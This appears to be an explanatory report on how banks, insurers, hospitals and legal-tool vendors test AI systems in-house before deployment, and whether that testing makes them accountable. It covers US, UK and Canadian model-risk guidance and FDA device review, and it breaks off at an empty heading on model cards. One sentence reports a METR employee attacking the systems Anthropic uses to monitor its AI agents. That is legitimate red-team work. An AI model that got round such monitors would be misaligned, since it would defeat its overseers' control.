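# In-house testing of AI before deployment as accountability in finance, healthcare and law

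## What in-house testing is and what accountability requires

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI system before an organisation uses it on real customers, patients or clients. In finance, healthcare and law, the organisation that builds, sells or uses the system usually runs the tests itself or controls the people who do. This is called in-house testing, or self-assessment. Regulators, customers and courts often have little other evidence of whether a system was fit for use, so it matters whether they can use a company's own tests to hold it accountable.

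A bank's credit-scoring model estimates the chance that a loan applicant will fail to repay. The bank's own modellers, or a vendor, fit it to past loans with known outcomes, holding some back to test it. These data are incomplete because the bank knows whether accepted applicants repaid but can only guess whether those it rejected would have. At a larger bank, a separate team then usually validates the model by checking that it works for its stated purpose. The results go to a risk committee and into a file that the bank's supervisor can ask to read, but the applicant does not see them.

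A hospital's sepsis alert reads patients' electronic records and warns staff of signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The company that sells the record system often builds the alert too, and tests it on stored records from hospitals it already works with. The hospital buying the alert may then run a local evaluation, which is a test on its own data. For example, it may let the software score patients for some weeks while nobody acts on the scores. Or it may rely on the vendor's figures alone. A committee of clinicians and IT staff sees any results, but the nurses who respond to the alert often don't, and patients almost never do.

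A law firm's AI research assistant is a language model that answers legal questions with citations, using a connected library of cases and statutes. The vendor, often a legal publisher, has its own staff lawyers write test questions and grade the answers. The firm may also run a pilot in which a few of its lawyers ask the tool questions from closed matters and check the answers. The partners who decide whether to buy the tool learn the pilot's results. Clients and judges generally hear nothing about the testing unless a false citation turns up in a filing.

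### Developers, deployers and kinds of assessor

The developer is the organisation that builds a system, and the deployer is the one that uses it in its own work. A bank with its own modellers is both. Hospitals and law firms are mostly deployers, which limits what they can test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the companies that build the most capable models hold most of the privileged information, while organisations elsewhere in the economy use tools that others built. The law firm's assistant may have two developers, the company that trained the language model and the publisher that turned it into a product.

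Standards bodies classify assessors by their interest in the outcome. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, a first-party assessor provides what is being tested, a second-party assessor has an interest in it as a user, and a third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A vendor testing its own sepsis alert is a first party, and a hospital testing it before purchase is a second party. A consultant working on the vendor's behalf and under its control counts as a first party.

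Writers on AI audits often use the same terms differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses "second-party" to mean an evaluator under contract, so a vendor's consultant counts as second-party rather than first-party even though the vendor still directs the work. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, which leaves unclear whether an auditor who takes no orders from a client but depends on its fees is independent.

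In-house testing, as defined above, includes both the vendor's test and the hospital's. It excludes independent re-tests, external audits and regulatory reviews. In an independent re-test, people who did not build, sell or commission the system test it again. In an external audit, an outside body assesses a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. In a regulatory review, a public authority with legal powers examines the system or the evidence for it.

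### What the figures in a test report mean

Suppose a sepsis alert gives nine patients a risk score from 0 to 100. Four of them have sepsis and score 90, 80, 70 and 40. The other five score 60, 50, 30, 20 and 10. If the alert sounds above 55, it catches three of the four patients with sepsis, which is a sensitivity of 75 per cent, and stays silent for four of the five without it, which is a specificity of 80 per cent. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 35, sensitivity rises to 100 per cent and specificity falls to 60 per cent.

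The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In this example, a sick patient can be paired with a well one in 20 ways, and the sick patient has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.90. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a vendor that quotes only an AUC has not told the hospital how many false alarms to expect.

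The share of alarms that are real also depends on how many patients are sick. On a ward where 40 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same alert with its threshold at 55 would catch 30 of them and raise 192 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. The same arithmetic applies to loans, with defaulters in place of patients with sepsis.

The usual measure for the legal assistant is the hallucination rate. A hallucination is an output that states something false or cites a source that does not support it. If the tool hallucinates on 30 of 200 questions, the rate is 15 per cent. If it declined to answer 50 of the 200 and the tester excludes those, the rate is 20 per cent. Someone also has to judge whether a cited case supports a sentence, and lawyers can disagree about that.

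### Accountability as a relation

In everyday use, "accountability" can mean openness, good management or decent behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted a definition precise enough to establish whether European Union bodies were accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or an audit office.

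Publishing information is not enough for accountability as Bovens defines it, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it. Consulting people before a decision does not count either, since accountability looks back at conduct. The definition does require the possibility of consequences, but someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament acts on it. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. A veto over the actor's decisions also qualifies.

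Accountability looks back at past conduct, so it fits a little awkwardly with a test done before use. A bank or hospital can account for how it tested the system and why it then went ahead. Expecting to have to do so may improve the test, since, as Bovens notes, actors anticipate a forum's bad opinion and adjust.

A forum can also be inside the organisation. In a hierarchy, a middle manager answers to those above and holds those below to account. A bank's validation team could be a forum for its modellers if it can provide what bank supervisors call effective challenge, which requires the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. The modellers would then be accountable to the bank, but this alone would not make the bank accountable to anyone else.

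Bovens wrote about public bodies, but researchers have since applied his model to algorithms. According to *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping about AI, any record may support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. A test report that no forum has seen does not yet do that. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public to the actor and the forum, because people harmed by a system need some way, often through the courts, to have the harm recognised and put right. Several organisations may also have contributed to that harm, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When a system misses a case of sepsis, for example, the vendor can blame the hospital's threshold and the hospital can blame the vendor's model.

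### Five questions about any test

The definition yields five questions that one can put to any test, whoever ran it:

1. Who set the pass mark?
2. Who sees the results?
3. Can an outsider repeat the test?
4. Can anyone stop or penalise use?
5. Is the tested system the one in use?

An organisation that chooses the standard it is judged by has already done part of the judging. With the nine patients above, a vendor could report a sensitivity of 75 or 100 per cent depending on the standard it chose, without changing the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that auditors should be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves.

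If nobody reads the results, there is no forum. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that organisations rarely share internal audit findings with outsiders. But practice varies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) surveyed methods of impact assessment, a structured review of whom a system might help or harm. It found that Canadian public bodies had to complete these assessments and publish them on a government portal, while Microsoft's staff filled in a similar template that the company did not publish.

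A reader who sees a test result but cannot rerun the test has to trust the organisation's choice of cases, exclusions and scoring. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition for independent evaluation, along with freedom from undue influence and the means to continue over time. The paper shows how easily participation can be mistaken for that ability. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks and translated data into Kiswahili, but no document shows that it ran the models. Repeating tests can change the conclusions, as it did when outside researchers re-tested a sepsis model and several legal research tools and found them weaker than their sellers claimed.

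Accountability depends partly on whether someone has the power to stop or penalise the use of an AI system. A supervisor may be able to bar a credit model, a hospital committee to switch off an alert, and a court to fine a lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing. A committee that can only advise has less power, though its findings may still persuade someone who can act.

The last question is what the account covers. Developers update models, hospitals change thresholds and patient populations shift, after which a sound test report describes a system that nobody is using. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

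### Three positions on self-assessment

Much of the public argument took shape in a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. In April 2023 it put 34 questions about AI accountability to the public. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), the agency's account of the replies, records more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals and about 175 from organisations. Industry supplied roughly 48 per cent of the organisational comments, advocacy groups 37 per cent and research bodies 15 per cent. The commenters chose to take part, so the replies are not a poll of public opinion.

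One camp holds that self-assessment against common standards is enough. Its members most often mean the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the same report, lists the Business Roundtable, which asked government to let industry assess itself, and the Developers Alliance, which wanted accountability measures to stay voluntary. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, called third-party audits immature as a way of detecting or reducing bias. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, was among those who objected to audit requirements that take no account of risk. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the Certification Working Group replied that this is small compared with the cost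 of developing the system.

Trade groups have kept to this position. BSA (2026), the business software association, opposed a California bill, SB 813, under which the state would register independent verification organisations. It supports a legal duty on both developers and deployers of high-risk AI to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments, but it had argued in an earlier comment to NTIA that forcing firms to publish those assessments would make them look less hard for problems. CCIA and SIIA (2026), two technology trade associations, told Massachusetts to establish first whether qualified auditors exist and what standards they would apply. Much of this case is about timing and would weaken as auditors and standards matured, but the concern that forced publication would make firms less candid would remain.

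Others deny that self-assessment can amount to accountability. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in a comment that Goodman quotes, "Assessments are themselves not a form of accountability". IEEE, the engineers' association, saw a clear conflict of interest in letting developers certify their own software, according to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024). Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, also distrusted auditors hired by the company.

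Later statements repeat the objection. In 2025 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that an independent third party, rather than the developer, should determine whether a clinical algorithm is explainable. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* distinguishes voluntary cooperation with government from demonstrable compliance with legal standards. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which proposes its own evaluation method to fill the gap, compares AI companies that grade their own products to firms that audit their own accounts or approve their own drugs. On this view, even a careful and candid self-evaluation fails because the evaluator is not independent. The comparison is weaker than it seems, though, because companies do prepare the accounts that auditors check, and drug firms run many of the trials that regulators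 review.

The remaining camp wants that division of labour for AI, with in-house tests providing material for outside review. NTIA also took this position. Goodman describes a chain in which disclosures feed independent evaluations, and these feed liability, regulation and market choices; a company's own test is an "accountability input". The agency granted that insiders have better access to the relevant material and that internal methods were more mature than external ones, but it judged self-assessments "unlikely to be sufficient", partly because organisations may be too lenient with themselves. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) adds that internal assessments could be one of the main things outside evaluators verify, but only to the extent that companies make them available.

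Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors secure access to non-public information, so that they can check a developer's safety claims against its records, staff and systems. There has been some movement toward this in practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an employee of METR, an AI evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. It also cites Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement applies to the companies that build the most capable models, not to a bank, hospital or law firm that uses one.

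## Rules for testing models in banks and insurers

Bank supervisors wrote guidance on model testing long before the current generation of AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and many state-chartered banks, issued the broader *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. Under both documents, the bank tests its own models and the supervisor examines how well it did so.

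### One credit model in a large US bank

Suppose a bank with $200 billion in assets wants a new model to estimate whether credit card applicants will default. The modellers start by writing a statement of purpose, usually with the lending staff who will use the model, and nobody outside the bank approves it. The purpose determines which data and tests are relevant, since a model built on long-standing customers may do badly on students with no credit history. The bank also enters the model in an inventory that its risk managers and examiners can read.

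The modellers then test the model on borrowers they left out when fitting it (out-of-sample testing) and on borrowers from a different period (out-of-time testing). They also compare it with alternative methods and check the quality of the data. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the full text behind SR 11-7, added that developers should try extreme inputs to find where a model becomes unreliable. The results go into a file for the validators, who may be the first people to read it who didn't work on the model.

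Validators assess conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. For the card model, they might ask how the modellers treated applicants the bank had rejected. They also compare predictions with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. If the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 accepted applicants would default within a year and 290 did, the miss counts as a failure only if it exceeds a threshold the bank set for itself. Monitoring continues the comparison after launch, as the economy and the bank's customers change. The validators, sometimes with help from outside consultants, report to the modellers, the lending managers and the risk committee.

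Validation achieves little without effective challenge. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC said that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives when they work separately from the modellers and when the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. The agencies warned against relying on lending staff to challenge a model, because people are less likely to question one whose results benefit them. For example, a lax credit card model may raise a manager's sales this year, before the defaults come.

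Internal auditors check whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, but they do not rebuild or revalidate the model. They typically report to the board's audit committee. Examiners from the OCC or the Federal Reserve may then ask for the inventory, the validation report and the audit findings. The examiners mostly read the bank's tests rather than run their own. They report their findings to the bank's managers, and the more serious ones to its board. US law keeps examination reports confidential, and a rejected applicant has a legal right only to the main reasons for the refusal.

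### What SR 26-2 changed

SR 11-7 applied to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to its size and use of models. SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and is relevant to smaller ones only if they have significant exposure to model risk. The agencies also narrowed the definition of "model risk", which in 2011 meant the potential for adverse consequences, including damage to a bank's reputation, and now means the potential for adverse financial consequences. Both definitions focus on the bank, but the new one gives even less consideration to applicants whom a faulty model wrongly rejects.

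Several instructions in SR 11-7, issued in 2011, became descriptions of good practice in SR 26-2, issued in 2026. In SR 11-7, the agencies told banks to review each model at least once a year and told directors to keep model risk within their tolerance. They also wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand it. Under SR 26-2, the frequency of validation depends on the model and on practical constraints, the board has no stated task, and the agencies describe adequate documentation only as helpful. When a model's errors exceed the bank's own thresholds, adjustment or redevelopment "is warranted" under SR 11-7 but "may be warranted" under SR 26-2.

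Validation still generally comes before a model's first use. But the agencies now accept that a bank might use a model before validation is complete, for example to meet an urgent business need. In that case, sound practice is to pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The 2011 letter already allowed for missing data, which is often outside a bank's control. Urgency is different because the bank decides what is urgent, and its customers then bear some of the harm from errors that validation might have caught.

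SR 11-7 said that staff with no responsibility for a model, and no stake in its approval, should generally validate it. SR 26-2 says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. It still lists sufficient independence among the conditions for effective challenge, and it mentions conflicts of interest between developers and validators. There is a fair argument for the change, since a separate department can approve everything it receives, while a skilled colleague of the developers can find flaws. However, the new test is harder to apply from outside, because an examiner can check separation from an organisation chart but needs time and modelling skill to judge rigour.

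The agencies also state that non-compliance with SR 26-2 will not lead to supervisory criticism. This restates rules they adopted in 2021, under which examiners may not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

Four months later, two of the three agencies narrowed that exception. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice now counts as unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or is likely to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. The rule, the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), took effect on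 2 November. It also limits "matters requiring attention", the formal findings that a bank must fix. Examiners can issue one for an imprudent practice only if the practice has caused similar financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. They can also issue one for an actual violation of banking law.

If examiners find that the card model's validators lacked the skill to question it, and cards are a small part of the bank's business, the weakness may merit only a "supervisory observation". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), an observation requires no action plan or report to the board, and most findings will now be observations. A model that wrongly rejects good applicants does little damage to the bank's finances, so examiners would probably need to find a breach of the law, such as fair-lending law, to go further.

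The agencies want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of policies, process and documentation. That would spare banks some paperwork, but outsiders rely mostly on documentation to judge an in-house test. In October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop the higher thresholds for criticizing banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. As Crowell & Moring note, examiners can still use observations to support a bank's ratings, and the rule does not bind state supervisors. The Federal Reserve has adopted similar limits, but only as guidance, which it could withdraw more easily than a rule.

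### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers machine-learning models that produce a credit score. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some autonomy, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and drafts a recommendation for the loan officer. Lending law and the general duty to operate safely still apply to that model, and the agencies expect the bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, agrees that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement.

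In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. It covers "super intelligence", which is what the OCC now calls AI technologies and their potential, following an executive order. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, vendors and internal audit, and links the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. For example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

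Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises steps a bank may take before deployment, such as recording a system's purpose, the data it can reach and when a person must review or suspend it. How independent the testing is may depend on how material the use is. None of this is compulsory, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports.

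Federal regulators had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cite six people who described growing efforts to contain AI risks. These examinations make banks answerable to regulators, but with no federal standard for testing generative AI, a bank cannot be sure in advance which answers will satisfy examiners.

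A standard may take some time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, said the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information on model risk, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's list of 2026 bulletins (OCC, 2026) runs to 2 December and includes no such request, although two bulletin numbers are missing.

### Models bought from vendors

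Many banks buy credit models from vendors, who may keep the code, data or method secret. SR 26-2 applies the same principles to these models as to those built in-house. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, data and performance, and have its own staff or outsiders validate the model. It should also document and justify any customisation.

A bank can do some of this testing without seeing inside the vendor's model. It can run the vendor's score on its own past applicants and check whether those with poor scores defaulted more often, or compare the score with a simpler model it has built. But it cannot repeat the vendor's development tests, so it may not learn whether the vendor tried twenty versions and reported the best. The bank may also not know when the vendor has updated the model unless the contract requires notice.

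In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that smaller banks might not need their own modellers, provided they chose vendor models that suited their size and business. The rules for vendors may soon change again, as the OCC proposed new guidance on third-party risk on 11 September 2026 and extended the comment period on 13 November.

### The UK and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. The principles apply to banks allowed to set their capital using internal models, but they cover all of those banks' models. The definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so a system that writes text can count as a model. The PRA expects validators to be independent of developers and to spend more effort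 on riskier models. Banks also assess themselves against the principles each year and should be able to give the PRA the result on request.

SS1/23 is a statement of expectations rather than a set of rules, much like the US guidance, but the UK also attaches responsibility to a named person. The PRA expects each bank to give one senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. Under the senior managers regime, which began in 2016, regulators can penalise a manager if the bank breaches a requirement in that manager's area, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. In 2023 the PRA fined a former chief information officer of TSB Bank £81,620 over a failed IT migration. No comparable case about a credit model is well known, and one badly tested model would not necessarily show that the manager had been careless. Still, a named manager has a personal reason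 to ask whether the validators can do their job. (The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, separately offers firms supervised testing of AI.)

Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks and has no equivalent of the $30 billion threshold. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, so it avoids the gap in SR 26-2. Each institution gives its models a risk rating, which determines how closely reviewers independent of the developers examine a model and who may approve it. Because the institution sets the rating itself, it largely decides how much scrutiny its models receive. OSFI can challenge the rating, and can order changes or require more capital if an institution manages its risks badly. The EU has gone further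 by classing credit scoring as high-risk under its AI Act.

### US insurers

US states supervise insurers, often with more concern for customers than for the insurer's finances. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, adopted a model bulletin on AI, and about half the states have since issued versions of it. Under the bulletin, an insurer should keep a written programme for its AI systems, test them for errors and unfair discrimination, and check those it buys from vendors. Regulators can ask for the programme and the test results during an investigation or examination. The bulletin is based on existing insurance law, so a state can penalise an insurer whose system discriminates unfairly, even if the insurer has the required documents.

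In 2024, New York's insurance regulator told insurers to test underwriting and pricing systems for unfair discrimination before using them, regularly afterwards, and after any material change. Colorado requires life insurers, and since 2025 car and health insurers too, to govern their use of outside consumer data and algorithms and to report to the state on compliance.

Insurers also have to file many of their prices with the state. Where the law requires prior approval, an insurer cannot charge a new car insurance rate until the regulator accepts it, and the regulator may ask for the statistical model behind the rate. The state can therefore stop a model before it affects anyone, which no US supervisor can do for an ordinary credit model. But this review covers prices, so it would not normally include a model that flags claims for possible fraud.

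### Capital models that need approval first

Banks need permission for models that set their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under the Basel framework, the international agreement on bank capital, some banks may calculate how much they need from their own estimates of default and loss. Lower estimates save them money by reducing the capital they need. Suppose a bank expects to lose 20 per cent of the value of each residential mortgage that defaults. If it puts the yearly chance of default at 1 per cent, the Basel formula requires about $2.0 million of capital for every $100 million of lending. At 0.5 per cent, it requires about $1.25 million.

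Supervisors therefore approve these models before banks rely on them. US rules require a bank to run its models alongside the existing calculation for at least four quarters, to the supervisor's satisfaction. The UK, Canada and the EU also require banks to get permission, and the UK and EU require the same of insurers that use internal models to set capital. Regulators set minimum standards for how default is defined and how long the data record must be, among other things. The Basel disclosure standards call for banks to publish predicted and actual default rates, so outsiders see some results. Supervisors can also review models after approval, as the European Central Bank did with models that banks were already using.

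Even in banking, outsiders cannot normally rerun a bank's tests of its models. The closest equivalent is the annual stress test in which Federal Reserve staff run data from the largest banks through the Federal Reserve's own models to estimate losses in a severe recession. This can show that a bank's own estimates look low, but it does not test the bank's model directly.

The answers to the five questions differ most on who can stop or penalise use:

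| Regime | Who set the pass mark? | Who sees the results? | Can an outsider repeat the test? | Can anyone stop or penalise use? | Is the tested system the one in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, SR 26-2 | The bank | Bank staff and examiners | Rarely; examiners mostly read files | The bank; supervisors mainly for material financial harm or a breach of law | The bank monitors it and chooses how often |
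| UK banks, SS1/23 | The bank, within PRA principles | Bank staff, and the PRA on request | Rarely | The bank; the PRA, which can also act against a senior manager | The bank monitors it, more closely for riskier models |
| Canada, E-23 (from May 2027) | The institution, which also rates the risk | The institution's staff and OSFI | Rarely | The institution; OSFI, through orders or higher capital | The institution monitors it according to its risk rating |
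| US insurers | Usually the insurer, subject to discrimination law | The insurer and state regulators | Sometimes in part, from rate filings | The insurer; the state, which can block some prices in advance | Varies by state; New York expects a new test after material changes |
| Capital models | The bank, within detailed regulatory standards | The bank and supervisor; the public sees summaries | Not directly; supervisors can compare results with other models | The supervisor, before and during use | Material changes need notice or new approval |

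## Rules for testing AI in healthcare and legal practice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a manufacturer's tests before a product goes on sale and can refuse the product, whereas bank examiners mostly review a bank's tests of models it has already decided to use. But the FDA has this power only over medical devices, and much of the software that helps clinicians make decisions either isn't legally a device or is one the FDA has chosen not to regulate. No US agency reviews legal AI tools before sale, so courts and bar authorities hold the lawyer responsible for what the tool produces.

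### How a manufacturer's tests reach the FDA

Suppose a company builds software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans, so that a radiologist looks at those scans first. It collects 400 stored scans from several hospitals, asks experienced radiologists to mark which ones show bleeding, and runs the software on them. The company then sends the FDA the software's sensitivity and specificity and explains how it chose the scans. FDA reviewers can ask for more data and can refuse clearance, but they don't normally run the software themselves. After clearance, the FDA publishes a short summary, usually with the main figures, and the company keeps the scans.

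Most products like this take the 510(k) route. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device of its choice that is already lawfully on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the company must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that its product is as safe and effective as the older one. The FDA usually accepts tests on stored scans as evidence and rarely asks for a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients while doctors use the software.

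A hospital can infer from an FDA clearance that the software did about as well on stored cases as a product the FDA had already accepted, but not that patients fare better or that the hospital's radiologists will get the same results with its scanners.

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A company with no comparable device to cite can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses a new type of low- or moderate-risk device and sets conditions for that type. Later manufacturers can claim equivalence to the first device authorised this way. Prenosis, a Chicago company, obtained De Novo authorisation for a sepsis tool in 2024.

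Developers often want to retrain a model after sale, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new 510(k). Since 2022 the law has let a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. The maker of the brain-scan software might propose to retrain it for a new make of scanner, and to release the update only if sensitivity stays above 90 per cent on 300 scans kept out of training. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release an update that meets this standard without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

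This kind of plan handles the pass mark and updates better than most other arrangements. An outside authority agrees to the pass mark before anyone knows the result, and each new version has to meet it. The company still runs and scores the test, though. FDA inspectors can examine the records later, but hospitals can do so only if their contract gives them that right. The FDA's definition of one type of imaging software includes having such a plan. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* explains that the FDA defined this type through the De Novo process, so other manufacturers can now use the 510(k) process for products of the same type.

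In October 2025 a petitioner asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI, including triage software like the example above, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Lunit, a radiology AI vendor, supported the exemption, arguing that for experienced manufacturers, repeating the process for every minor update brings "diminishing returns for safety" while raising costs and delaying access, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. A group opposing the exemption replied that FDA review "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms that could harm patients".

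The FDA denied the request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review on 1 April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, it cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. It also said that earlier clearances for similar devices did not remove the need to review new ones, and it would not accept manufacturer-led plans in place of review. Reviewing these devices is a considerable workload, as the FDA cleared at least 255 of them through 510(k) in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Some cleared devices have been recalled, which shows that review does not catch every problem.

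### Decision support that the FDA does not review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA explains which software it considers excluded in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued this guidance on 6 January to replace a stricter 2022 version, then reissued it on 29 January.

The law firm Covington, writing about the 6 January text, lists four conditions that software must meet to escape device regulation:

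1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

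A program that compares a patient's prescriptions with published guidelines and shows the doctor the relevant passage would normally qualify.

In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, or a risk score for a particular disease. It now uses "enforcement discretion" for some of these products, meaning that it could regulate them but chooses not to. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) gives an example from the FDA's guidance, a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the tool predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the company would need FDA review before selling it. The company would also face FDA oversight if the tool used genetic data with no established relevance.

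The sepsis alert probably remains a device. The FDA put software that predicts sepsis on its list of devices in 2022, according to TechTarget's *FDA Releases Guidance on AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The agency still regulates tools for urgent decisions because clinicians have little time to check the reasoning. But a score that predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month might fall outside review, depending on its inputs and how clearly its basis is explained.

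Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, said the new guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". There is a reasonable legal and practical case for the change. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. Covington points out that the 2022 version seemed to require developers to offer a list of options even where only one treatment was appropriate. Cooley, another law firm, notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors routinely make urgent decisions. It adds that the FDA cites only one article, published in an aeronautics journal in 2004, to support its concern that doctors will defer to software too readily.

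Gonzalez and Newberger, who also advise device companies, agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score can harm patients if nobody has validated it properly. They also found it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. The National Law Review notes that the agency had defended some of the same positions a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them.

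The law firms disagree about how much has changed, and Covington sees no fundamental shift. Either way, a developer usually decides for itself whether its product meets the conditions and need not tell the FDA what it decided. The developer has some room for interpretation because the guidance does not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate" and does not discuss AI directly. According to Cooley, the FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that lacks verification and validation. An exempt product should therefore have passed some test, but the FDA would not ordinarily see the results.

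### Model cards in health records

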